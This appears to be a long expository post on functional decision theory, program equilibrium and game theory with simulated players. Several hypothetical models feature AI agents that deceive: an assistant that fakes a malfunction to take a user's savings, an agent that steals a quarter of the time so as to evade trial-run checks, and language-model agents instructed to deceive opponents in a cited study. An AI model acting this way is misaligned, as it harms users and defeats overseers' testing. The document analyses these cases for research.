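In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting a choice involve nothing like running the chooser's algorithm. A predictor in Newcomb's problem might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Followers of functional decision theory would apparently treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. MacAskill thinks the theory then loses much of its appeal, since the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

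MacAskill then constructs two series of cases. Both start with a physical process, like the smoking lesion, that makes people tend to take one box and also causes the opaque box to contain the money. Followers of FDT take both boxes in this case. The first series adds a person who looks at the process, sees that it will make the chooser take one box, and puts the money in. Since there is now a predictor, followers of FDT would presumably take one box. In other cases in this series, the person only partly understands what she is doing, or doesn't understand it at all. In the second series, nobody is added, and the process itself gradually becomes more complicated and more like an agent. FDT's advice has to switch at some point in both series, and he finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could alter what a rational person should do.

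Abram Demski, who defends FDT, replied to MacAskill that every decision theory's advice switches at some point. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a tiny change can reverse their ranking. In CDT, a small change in the bias of a coin that determines what causes what can switch the advice.

In Demski's examples, however, the values of the acts change gradually, so the acts are almost equally good at the point where the advice switches. If subjunctive dependence is all or nothing, the values jump. Against a Ben who is 80% accurate, paying goes from 1 worse than keeping to 0.8 better as soon as his model becomes similar enough to count. Demski's reply therefore works only if subjunctive dependence comes in degrees.

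### Influence by degrees

Another of Demski's replies suggests how it could. Suppose you are Scottish, and you take both boxes partly because of a fairy tale that a tenth of Scots, including you, grew up with. If you imagine your reasoning leading you to take one box instead, perhaps you should imagine the rest of that tenth doing the same. This may or may not be enough to change what the predictor expects of Scots.

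Suppose the predictor expects every Scot to do what most Scots do. The tenth then determines the prediction only if the other Scots who take one box make up between 40% and 50% of the population. If you consider every figure from 0% to 90% equally likely, the probability of this is 1/9. With Newcomb's stakes, a 1/9 chance of determining the prediction is worth about $111,000, far more than the $1,000 you give up. In the giving game it is worth only 0.33, less than the 1 you give up. So even a predictor who uses only nationality might give followers of FDT a reason to take one box, provided some of the people in his records reasoned as they do, which Neal doubted.

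The same idea applies to a sketch. Suppose that with probability k, Ben reproduces the part of Ann's reasoning that settles her choice, and otherwise he guesses from her group. His overall accuracy can stay at 80% if his guesses from the group become less accurate as k increases. Ann should then count only the shared reasoning as depending on her, which makes paying worth 3k − 1 more than keeping. The table shows the advantage of paying under each theory.

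| k | Accuracy of Ben's guesses from the group | EDT | FDT by degrees | CDT with thirding, if Ann might be the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.80 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.20 | 75% | 0.80 | −0.40 | −0.33 |
| 0.33 | 70% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 67% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

A follower of EDT pays in every row, because it makes no difference to her whether d comes from shared reasoning or from a shared background. The last column assumes that whenever Ben reproduces the deciding part of Ann's reasoning, he runs a full simulation that she cannot tell from herself. If he only works through a list of her usual considerations, a follower of CDT keeps in every row, because she knows she is real.

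FDT's advice still switches at k = 1/3, but the values it assigns no longer jump. With Newcomb's stakes, the advice switches at k = 0.001, so followers of FDT would take one box against almost any predictor who uses even a little of their reasoning. This partly answers MacAskill's complaint that they would usually take both boxes.

Ann could also try to get degrees of dependence from uncertainty about her own procedure. Until she finishes deliberating, she doesn't know what it will output, much as a person doesn't know the answer to a long sum before working it out. She could ask how likely Ben's model is to output "pay" if her procedure does, and how likely if it doesn't. Yudkowsky and Soares mention the hope of building "an evidential version of FDT" in this way, but they note that nobody has defined such conditional probabilities for false logical statements. Demski reports that *logical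 induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to unproven mathematical claims, has so far yielded something closer to EDT.

The series shows why this is a problem. If Ann doesn't know her group, the output of her procedure is evidence about her group as well as about the reasoning she shares with Ben. The difference between the two probabilities is then 0.6 in every row, as it is for EDT. This removes the jump, but also the distinction between a predictor and a lesion, which was the reason for preferring FDT to EDT. To keep that distinction, followers of FDT must separate the shared reasoning from everything else that connects the two agents, so they still need to know where the arrows go.

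### Whether there is a fact about the algorithm

MacAskill's deeper objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a predictor is running. He imagines a foreign calculator that is just like ours except that it shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. If the sign means what it means to us, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then flips its sign, which is a different algorithm. If the sign means "positive" in that country, it runs the same algorithm as ours. MacAskill thinks that there are really just two physical processes, and that which algorithm they run depends on how we choose to interpret them. If so, whether a predictor is running the chooser's algorithm also depends on how we choose to interpret him, even if he simulates her.

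*Pragmatic FDT*, a version of the theory proposed in July 2026, is designed to avoid this problem. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* counts two processes as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns it into the other. The two calculators are equivalent because adding or removing a minus sign turns each answer from one into the other's answer, whatever the sign means to users.

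MacAskill anticipated this kind of answer and objected that if any relabelling will do, too many things become equivalent. Some part of the US economy might happen to match a person's decision procedure, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing with her choice. Pragmatic FDT therefore requires the agent to understand the match well enough to gain by acting on it, and nobody has found such a match between a brain and the US economy. The requirement rules out the absurd cases, but it makes Ann's influence depend partly on her skill at finding matches. The post accepts this and concludes that agents with different abilities may rightly choose differently.

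Demski answers that the degree of dependence could be part of an agent's beliefs, like her prior probabilities, so no outside fact has to settle it. He concedes that this makes the theory more indeterminate. He also points out that anyone who thinks suffering depends on what computations an organism performs already needs facts about which computation is running. The argument that a follower of CDT should take one box because she might be a simulation relies on functionalism, so it too fails if there is no fact about which algorithm a simulation runs.

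### Recognising a model of oneself

An agent who follows pragmatic FDT first works out the CDT act. She then looks for processes in the world that match her own decision process, and weights each match by the probability q that it is real. She acts on a match if doing so has a higher expected value than the CDT act. In the giving game, suppose Ann expects nothing from Ben if the match is illusory. Paying is then worth 3q − 1 more than keeping, so she pays when q exceeds 1/3. The match need not be complete. Two negotiators from the same culture might match only in how they respond to a very low offer, which is enough if the decision is about such an offer.

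The post uses these rules to go through a series like MacAskill's:

| Predictor in Newcomb's problem | Recommended choice |
|---|---|
| Goes by nationality | Both boxes |
| Perceptive person relying on instinct | Usually both boxes |
| Simulates the chooser | One box |
| Simulates a chooser who can tell whether she is simulated | One box if simulated, both if real |

The post accepts that the advice switches twice, since each switch marks the point where a useful match appears or changes. But the second row is hard to reconcile with the theory's own rule, because the post also accepts that the perceptive person's prediction has a real connection with the chooser's decision process. With Newcomb's stakes, even a 1% probability that this connection responds to the chooser's decision is worth $10,000, ten times the cost of leaving the transparent box. Taking both boxes makes sense only if the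 perceptive person is reading something that would be the same whatever the chooser decided, such as a generally greedy manner.

None of these rules requires the matching process to be about the agent. Schwarz shows what this means for the original FDT with the example of a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children. His father counts because he used the same procedure, although he made no forecast of his son and perhaps never thought about him. Ben's sketch of Ann may fail to count because it leaves too much out, even if he has studied her for years.

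Experiments can partly settle whether a sketch follows Ann's reasoning or only something that accompanies it. Pragmatic FDT recommends testing predictors with randomised trials to see whether they track a decision process or a superficial correlation such as a gene. For example, an experimenter could give a random half of a group of players a persuasive new argument for paying before Ben makes his forecasts. Ben would not know who had heard it. If he used a table, his forecasts would be the same for both halves. If he used a full simulation, they would change along with the players' choices. If he used a sketch, they would change only as far as it captured the reasoning that the argument affected.

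Ann could estimate k from such a trial without imagining anything impossible. But the trial measures the effect of changing people's reasoning before Ben makes his forecast. A follower of CDT can accept the result and still keep her money, because Ben has already made his forecast by the time she chooses.

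## Two programs that run each other

In the examples so far, only Ben has modelled Ann, and he has finished before she chooses. Now suppose that each of them writes a computer program to play the giving game for them. When the game starts, each program receives the other's source code as input and then pays or keeps. Game theorists call this a *program game*. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term *program equilibrium* for a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

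The simplest cooperative program pays if the other program's code is identical to its own, and keeps otherwise. If both players submit it, both programs pay. If Ann submits anything else, Ben's program keeps, so she earns at most 0 instead of 2. Tennenholtz showed that the same method can support any outcome, fair or not, in which both players earn at least what they could guarantee themselves, which is 0 in the giving game. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, interviewed by Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, gave an example in which one program always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time. In the giving game, the generous player would earn 0.8 and the other 2.4. The generous player accepts this because the other program would keep if the generous player submitted any different code.

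When programs cooperate only if their code matches, one extra space is enough to make both keep instead of cooperating. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, therefore considered this kind of cooperation unlikely in practice and looked for a program that responds to what the other program does, however it is written.

### The endless regress and a way out

The obvious method is to run the other program and copy its choice. This works if only one player tries it, but if both do, Ann's program runs Ben's, which runs Ann's, and so on, and neither ever produces an answer.

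Oesterheld's solution is to let the program stop at random. With a small probability e, it pays without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it, and copies the result. This *grounded program* takes only a few lines of code. If both players submit it with e = 0.05, Ann's program runs as follows:

| Level | Program running | Chance of getting this far | Chance of stopping here |
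|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ann's real program | 1.000 | 0.050 |
| 1 | Ben's, simulated by Ann's | 0.950 | 0.048 |
| 2 | Ann's, simulated by the simulated Ben's | 0.903 | 0.045 |
| 3 | Ben's, simulated one level further down | 0.857 | 0.043 |

Suppose the run stops at level 3. The simulated copy of Ben's program at that level pays outright. The copy of Ann's program at level 2 receives this result and pays, the copy of Ben's at level 1 does the same, and then Ann's real program pays. The result would be the same if the run stopped at any other level.

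The average number of levels, counting the real program, is 1 + (1 − e) + (1 − e)² + …, which equals 1/e. With e = 0.05, the average is 20 runs, 19 of them simulations, and fewer than 1% of games need more than 100 runs. The post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* still criticises the method for long running times, and Filan finds the repetition wasteful because the additional levels change nothing. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the number of levels at random and skip the simulations.

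Ben's real program runs a separate series of simulations with its own random numbers. It may stop at level 40 while Ann's stops at level 3. Neither program observes the other's real run, but both pay because every series ends in the same answer. Oesterheld compares this to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. The level where the program stops corresponds to the first round.

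To see whether this is an equilibrium, suppose Ann submits some other program, which pays Ben's grounded program with probability p. Ben's program then pays with probability e + (1 − e)p, so d, comparing a program of Ann's that always pays with one that always keeps, is 1 − e. Ann earns

3[e + (1 − e)p] − p = 3e + (2 − 3e)p.

She does best by always paying as long as e is at most 2/3, that is, as long as d is at least the usual threshold, c/b = 1/3. Oesterheld (2022) gives the same limit on e in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, for a game whose payoffs are each 1 higher than the giving game's.

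### An influence that everyone accepts

Followers of CDT have no objection to submitting the grounded program. Ben's program takes Ann's code as input, so her choice of code causally affects what his program does. Decision theorists who disagree about psychological twins can therefore all accept submitting this program.

However, Ann has influence only through her choice of program, not through the program's individual acts. If her program tosses a coin to decide, Ben's program simulates it with a different toss, so for anyone who knows her code, her program's act gives no further information about what Ben's program does. If Ann could secretly override her program after Ben's had read it, she would be back in the original problem, where keeping dominates.

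The programs follow fixed rules and have nothing to deliberate about. If they were agents, each would have good reason to wonder whether it was real or simulated. When two grounded programs with e = 0.05 meet, Ann's code runs 20 times on average, including runs inside Ben's simulations, and only one of those runs is real.

### When the simulation makes mistakes

So far the programs have simulated each other perfectly. Suppose instead that whenever a program reads the result of its simulation, there is a probability h that it mistakes "pay" for "keep" or the reverse. Let x be the probability that a grounded program pays another of its kind. The copy it simulates also pays with probability x, so it reads "pay" with probability

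(1 − h)x + h(1 − x) = h + (1 − 2h)x.

It acts on that reading unless it has already stopped and paid outright. Therefore

x = e + (1 − e)[h + (1 − 2h)x],

and solving for x gives

x = [e + (1 − e)h] / [1 − (1 − e)(1 − 2h)].

With e = 0.05, small errors have large effects:

| Error rate h | Two grounded programs pay with probability x | Each earns | A program that always pays would earn against one of them |
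|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 1.34 | 1.86 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.21 | 1.72 |

The errors accumulate because an average run contains 19 readings. If one reading in twenty is wrong, there is about one error per run. A single error turns "pay" into "keep", and every level above copies it. A second error turns it back, so the real program keeps whenever the number of errors is odd. As e approaches 0 while h stays above 0, the number of readings grows and x falls to 1/2, which is no better than a coin toss.

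A smaller e gives better protection against selfish opponents, because a program that always keeps earns 3[e + (1 − e)h] against the grounded program. But a smaller e also means more levels and more errors. If h = 0.05, lowering e from 0.05 to 0.01 reduces the cooperation rate from 67% to 55%.

Ben's program still responds strongly to Ann's. It pays with probability 0.9525 if hers always pays and 0.0975 if hers always keeps, so

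d = (1 − e)(1 − 2h) = 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855.

With d this far above 1/3, Ann gains by paying as often as possible. A program that always pays earns her 1.86 against Ben's grounded program. A grounded program of her own earns only 1.34, because it often keeps in response to a move that Ben's program never made. Two grounded programs are therefore no longer in equilibrium. Two programs that always pay would not be in equilibrium either, since either player could earn 3 by switching to keeping.

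Raising e restores the equilibrium. Ann wants to pay more often whenever d is above 1/3, but errors prevent two grounded programs from always paying, so d has to fall to exactly 1/3. With h = 0.05, this happens when e is about 0.63. Two such programs pay 97% of the time and earn 1.94 each. But this equilibrium is weak, like Spohn's dependency equilibria in which both acts have positive probability. Against such a program, Ann earns 1.94 whatever program she submits, even one that always keeps, so she has no positive reason to cooperate.

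*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* describes a related program, NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. NicerBot is not a best response to itself either, in its case because it is too generous. If it adds five percentage points, a program that cooperates with it 95% of the time still receives 3 every time, and earns 2.05 instead of the 2 it would earn by always cooperating.

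### Programs that prove things about each other

A program can avoid nested runs by reasoning about the other program's code. Suppose Ann's program searches for a mathematical proof that Ben's program will pay it. It pays if it finds one and keeps otherwise. Ben's program does the same. Both programs pay, even though each seems to need a proof about the other's proof search, which looks like another endless regress.

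The explanation is *Löb's theorem*, a result in mathematical logic. Let P be any statement. The theorem says that if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. This is surprising because a proof system cannot in general prove that whatever it proves is true. For the two programs, let P be the statement that both pay:

1. If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other pays.
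2. Each program will then pay, so P will be true.
3. The proof system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves P. Both programs find the proof and pay.

A real program must eventually stop searching for a proof. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) derive the same result in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. They also formalised their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof.

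The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. If both search for a proof that the other will keep, and pay only if they don't find one, the steps above apply with "pay" and "keep" exchanged, so both programs keep. Duclaux and colleagues settled the mixed case, in which the first program keeps unless it can prove that the second pays, and the second pays unless it can prove that the first keeps. Exchanging "pay" and "keep" throughout turns each program into the other, so they must act in opposite ways. The first program needs a proof before it pays, so it never pays a program that keeps. It must therefore keep while the second pays, which gives the first program's owner 3 and the other player −1.

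Löbian programs, which rely on this theorem, also cooperate with grounded programs. Oesterheld's simplest example is a program that pays if it can prove "if I pay, the other pays". A grounded program either pays outright or copies the other program's move, so it is certain to pay if the Löbian program does. The proof is easy to find and doesn't require Löb's theorem. A player can therefore write a grounded program without knowing whether the other player will write a Löbian one. Programs that look for identical code cooperate with neither kind.

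This compatibility depends on perfect simulation. If a grounded program sometimes misreads its simulation, it is no longer certain to pay, so a sound proof system cannot prove that it will. A Löbian program that requires such a proof will keep, and with e = h = 0.05 its owner earns 0.29. A more tolerant version could search for a proof that, if it pays, the other program will pay with probability at least 0.9. It would find one and pay, and its owner would earn 1.86.

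Proofs also require code that one can reason about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that a large neural network is easy to run, but it may be impossible to prove anything useful about its output.

### Paying a program that always pays

Grounded programs pay even opponents that would have paid them anyway. Against a program that always pays, Ann's grounded program earns her 2, when not paying would have earned her 3. Filan considers this a flaw, since an agent that cooperated with every object that couldn't respond to it would waste a great deal.

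*PrudentBot*, a Löbian program, is meant to avoid this by also checking what its opponent does against a program that always keeps. If the opponent would pay that program, PrudentBot keeps. A grounded program always has a probability e of paying, so an unmodified PrudentBot does not cooperate with it. Oesterheld gives PrudentBot a tolerance θ, so that its opponent need only keep with probability at least θ against a program that always keeps. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − e.

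Oesterheld doubts that exploiting an unconditional payer is always wise. Suppose Ben chooses at random from a list of programs. The first always pays, the second pays only if Ann's program would pay the first, the third pays only if hers would pay the second, and so on. When Ann's program meets the one that always pays, it might be in the real game or in a simulation run by the second program. Keeping could then lose it more than it gains. So whether to exploit the unconditional payer depends on how likely it is that a clever opponent wrote it. In a tournament, Oesterheld would expect many programs to be simple failures and would try to exploit them.

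### When programs see only part of each other

Players often know something about each other's programs without having the full code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. The information might come from test runs, or from knowing that the same company made both programs. A Löbian program can be adapted to pay if the opponents that provably pay it have a combined probability of at least α. But this version is exploitable, because the real opponent may be one of the programs that don't pay.

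Duclaux and colleagues then ask when such partial information makes no difference. Suppose Ann can always replace her program with one that looks the same to Ben's but acts differently. If Ben's program pays, she can gain 1 by switching to a lookalike that keeps. They prove that if both players can always make such a replacement, the equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs have the same outcomes as the equilibria of the original game. In the giving game, both programs therefore keep, however much else they reveal about themselves.

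For example, Ben's program may test Ann's on a set of sample inputs. If the real game uses an input outside this set, Ann can submit a program that passes every test and then keeps in the real game. The grounded program avoids this problem because it runs Ann's program on exactly the input her program receives in the real game, so nothing in the input distinguishes the test from the game.

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with Prisoner's Dilemma programs at different levels of transparency. Equilibria could sustain more cooperation when transparency was higher. Higher transparency also increased cooperation in an evolutionary model where programs with above-average payoffs became more common. The researchers leave open whether this holds in general, since extra information changes a program's inputs and so may change its behavior.

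### More simulations and more players

A grounded program that sometimes mispredicts its opponent cannot reliably correct for this by running several simulations and going by the majority, because the simulations may never end. If each program starts two simulations instead of one, each of those starts two more, and the number grows faster than random stopping can reduce it. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, if e is below 1/2, the chance that the process ever ends is at most e/(1 − e), or about 5% when e = 0.05. The same problem arises in three-player games, where each program has two opponents to simulate.

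Their solution is to set the maximum depth of simulation in advance. Each program receives a long list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and counts how many come before the first one below e. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, including itself, and gives them the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. The simulated programs therefore stop at the same number in the list, and the depth cannot exceed the original count. Many of the simulations are identical, so storing their results keeps the average running time finite.

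These programs in effect simulate a repeated game, in which they can respond to everything that happened in earlier rounds. The payoffs they can sustain depend on whether the players share the list of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the players do share it, the programs can sustain any payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their acts, as long as each player gets more than the others could limit her to. A device that simulated the players jointly would have much the same effect.

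Without a shared list, the programs can achieve less. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with some of the gold gets 14, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose one pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, using its private random numbers. The other two simulate it with different numbers, so each detects the defection only some of the time, and often only one of them does. The defector earns an average of 10.75 if the others respond by hiring lawyers and 10.66 if they respond by defecting too. Both are more than the 10 it would get if everyone cooperated, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues prove that no program that uses its opponents' code only by running it can solve this problem, as long as the programs don't deliberately run forever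 in response to defection.

The giving game is easier because it has *additively separable* payoffs, meaning that each player's act adds a fixed amount to each player's payoff, whatever the others do. Cooper and colleagues show that in all such games, private random numbers are enough to sustain any payoffs the players could reach by acting independently, provided each player gets more than the minimum the others could force on her. In the giving game, this includes the payoffs from mutual cooperation.

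Another example shows the value of a second simulation when only one program simulates the other. Player 1 has $3, which she can keep or send to player 2. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and player 2 either returns $4 or keeps all $6. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's once and sends the $3 if the simulated program returns the $4. Player 2 then does best with a program that returns the $4 with 75% probability, which earns $2.25 on average, compared with $2 for one that always returns it. If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the $3 only if both return the $4, player 2 can't do better than always returning it.

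### How well language models read and write such programs

Until recently, most research on program games consisted of theorems about hand-written programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can read and write programs for these games. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models to predict from the code whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They removed the comments and the strategies' names to keep the models from simply recognising well-known strategies. In a harder version, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

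OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 88.0% correct when the code omitted the strategies' names and 84.2% on the harder version. Smaller models improved greatly when asked to reason step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. On average, the models were less accurate with programs that used random numbers, as the grounded program does. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so later ones can probably do better.

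An accuracy of 88% corresponds to d = 0.76 if the model is equally good at recognising both kinds of program. That could easily be enough for the giving game, where a program reads its opponent once. But nested readings would be a problem, because two grounded programs with e = 0.05 would pay each other only 59% of the time if every level misread the next 12% of the time. A language model's errors may also be systematic, in which case running it again would not correct them. These errors matter for proposals such as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which uses language models as "approximate interpreters" of other agents' code to make program equilibrium practical.

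Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the language model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages, each with ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Between stages, the agents could read their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to maximise it without deception, and some to deceive when it helped. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents but did not do substantially better than them.

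The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first stage and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other by studying the opponent's previous program between stages, and only 9.9% of the later programs showed no response to it. Their programs became simpler and came to resemble tit for tat, which works in a repeated game without reading any code. In a second game, where players move around a grid collecting coins, one agent wrote a program that simulated its opponent's next move, using a crude model in which the opponent always takes the best immediate option.

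In an evolutionary model based on the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population was stable if its agents were all non-deceptive or all deceptive. In the coin game, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over. The experiment shows that language models can understand and respond to one another's programs, but it is weak evidence that they would cooperate by reading code in a single game, because the Prisoner's Dilemma was repeated.

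People have not always made good use of visible code either. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* describes an early tournament with 21 entries in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. In a later tournament that Filan took part in, many programs only looked for a string of characters that signalled cooperation. Oesterheld recalled a tournament whose winning program contained such signals and defected anyway.

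## Players who can pay to simulate, or simulate the game together

The programs that read each other did so for free. But checking what another agent will do usually takes time and money, and often only one side can do it. That side may be tempted to skip the check to save money, and the other side may act on the expectation that it will.

### A look that costs $7,000

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study this problem with a trust game. Alice has $100,000 in savings and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If the assistant cooperates, it makes a profit of $50,000, which she and Bobble share equally. If it defects, it pretends to malfunction and Bobble takes the whole $150,000. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars with Alice's first, are these:

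| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts Bobble, it does better by defecting. She expects this and walks out, so both get nothing.

Now Bobble shares part of the assistant's code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox and learn what it will do. If she pays, she trusts Bobble when the simulated assistant cooperates and walks out when it defects. The simulation is always accurate, and the assistant either doesn't notice that it is being simulated or cannot react to it.

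Bobble still won't always cooperate. If it did, Alice would save the $7,000 and trust it blindly, and then defecting would pay. In equilibrium both sides randomise, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. Let y be the probability that Bobble defects. Alice's two options are worth

- 25(1 − y) − 100y = 25 − 125y if she trusts blindly, and
- 25(1 − y) − 7 = 18 − 25y if she simulates.

These are equal when y = 0.07. Let s be the probability that Alice simulates, and suppose she otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. Bobble earns 25 by cooperating, whether or not she simulates. By defecting, it earns 150 if she doesn't simulate and nothing if she does, which averages 150(1 − s). Cooperating and defecting earn Bobble the same when s = 5/6. So Bobble defects 7% of the time, Alice simulates five times in six, and on average Alice earns $16,250 and Bobble earns $25,000.

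The bad outcome is still possible. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, even simulating isn't worth the money, so she walks out, and Bobble gains nothing by becoming more honest.

In the good equilibrium, Alice always trusts a Bobble that cooperates and has a 1/6 probability of trusting one that defects, so d is 5/6. She has a selfish reason to respond to what she foresees, since she wants to hand her savings only to an honest assistant. A forecaster in the giving game has no selfish reason to reward generosity.

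### Why cheaper simulation leaves some defection

If simulating costs c thousand dollars, the same calculation gives y = c/100, while s remains 5/6:

| Cost of simulating | Bobble defects | Alice simulates | Alice earns | Bobble earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 83% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 83% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 83% | $6,250 | $25,000 |

Making simulation cheaper doesn't make Alice check more often, because how often she has to check depends on how much Bobble could gain by defecting. It instead reduces how often Bobble can get away with defecting. Alice pays for a simulation only if the losses it prevents are worth at least its cost, so Bobble must defect just often enough to make checking worthwhile. Defection disappears only as the cost falls to zero. If simulation costs $20,000 or more, Alice gains nothing from it.

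Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every *generalised trust game*, allowing simulation at a low enough cost adds an equilibrium that both players prefer. Roughly, this is a game in which both players would gain if the simulated player could commit to an action in advance.

### Games where simulation is useless or harmful

The giving game does not meet this condition. Suppose Ann can pay to learn whether Ben will pay her. Keeping is better for her whatever she learns, so she won't pay anything for the information. In the model, a player who simulates then does what is best for her given what she has seen, so Ann can't credibly promise to reward Ben.

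In other games, simulation helps one player at the other's expense. If Alice wins by guessing a number that Bob has picked, she gains by simulating him and he loses. More surprisingly, the simulator can be the one who loses. In the next game, player 1 chooses the row and can simulate player 2:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, player 2 chooses Left, which is better for her in both rows, and player 1 answers with Down and gets 2. If player 1 simulates, player 2 can choose Right and rely on player 1 to see it and answer with Up. Player 1 then gets only 1. So the ability to simulate can hurt player 1 even if simulation is free and optional. *Entry and espionage with noisy signals* gives a business example, in which a firm spies on a monopolist before deciding whether to enter its market. If both firms know how accurate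 the spying is, the monopolist gains from greater accuracy, and a very accurate device leaves the spying firm worse off.

Cheap simulation can hurt both players if their cooperation depends on a secret. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two partners can found a successful company, and one would protect their profits with a four-letter password. The other would never risk prison on a guess, but with cheap simulation he could find out the password and steal the money, so the first partner would refuse to found the company. In some other games, both players do best if simulation is neither free nor too expensive, because one would be treated unfairly if simulation never happened and the other if it always did.

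### Learning the odds but not the outcome

So far Alice has learned exactly what Bobble will do, even if its assistant decides at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulation that reveals only the probability of each action. Bob sends a robot to borrow $100,000 from Alice. If she trusts it and it cooperates, each of them earns 20. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Simulating the robot costs 2.

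If Alice could foresee the robot's act, Bob would defect 2% of the time, by the earlier calculation. But suppose she learns only that the robot cooperates with probability r. Trusting it is then worth 20r − 100(1 − r) to her, which is at least zero if r is at least 83.3%. Bob has no reason to send a robot that cooperates more often than that, since Alice has already spent the 2 by the time she decides whether to trust it. But trusting such a robot earns her nothing on average, so paying to simulate it loses her 2. She therefore stops simulating, however small the cost, and Bob sends a robot that always defects, so she walks out.

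It does help if Alice can trust the robot partially, for example by keeping her money somewhere safer but less profitable:

| | Alice trusts fully | Alice trusts partially | Alice walks out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot cooperates** | 20 each | 10 each | Nothing for either |
| **Robot defects** | Alice loses 100, Bob gains 100 | Alice loses 25, Bob gains 25 | Nothing for either |

Alice now prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85, or 88.2%, of the time. Bob wants full trust, so he has the robot cooperate exactly that often, which leaves Alice an average of 5.9 before the cost of simulating. In equilibrium, he sends this robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates 31% of the time and otherwise trusts partially. She earns about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

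This works only because the robot cannot see how much Alice trusts it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if the robot sees her choice before acting, letting her learn its probabilities never adds an equilibrium that both players prefer. But this weaker simulation protects secrets. If Bob lets his robot choose a password at random, Alice learns only that every password is equally likely.

A simulation may also be a single trial run, as when one program tested the other once before sending it $3. The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (2025). The agent gets three times as much from stealing its user's money as from investing it, but the user hands over the money only if the agent invests in one trial run. Since the agent can't tell the trial from the real choice, it does best by stealing a quarter of the time.

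### Two players at the same screen

Simulating both players together can produce cooperation in the giving game, which one player's simulation of the other cannot. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, imagine a device that uses two AI agents' code to simulate them playing each other, then shows both agents the result before they play for real.

A single simulation isn't enough to get the agents to pay. The simulated agents see an empty screen, while the real ones see a finished game. A real agent therefore knows that she is real and that her act can no longer affect the other, so she keeps her money. The simulated agents foresee this, so they have no reason to pay either.

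The device therefore gives the simulated agents a device of their own, which shows them a further simulation, and so on. To stop this going on forever, the device runs a further simulation only with probability p at each level. When it refuses, the agents at that level must act without having seen anything. Their acts appear on the screen one level up, the agents there act, and the results pass upwards until the real agents have seen every simulated game and play their own. With three simulations, the order is as follows:

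| Order of play | Where | Games already seen | Affects real payoffs directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Innermost simulation | 0 | No |
| 2 | Middle simulation | 1 | No |
| 3 | Outermost simulation | 2 | No |
| 4 | Reality | 3 | Yes |

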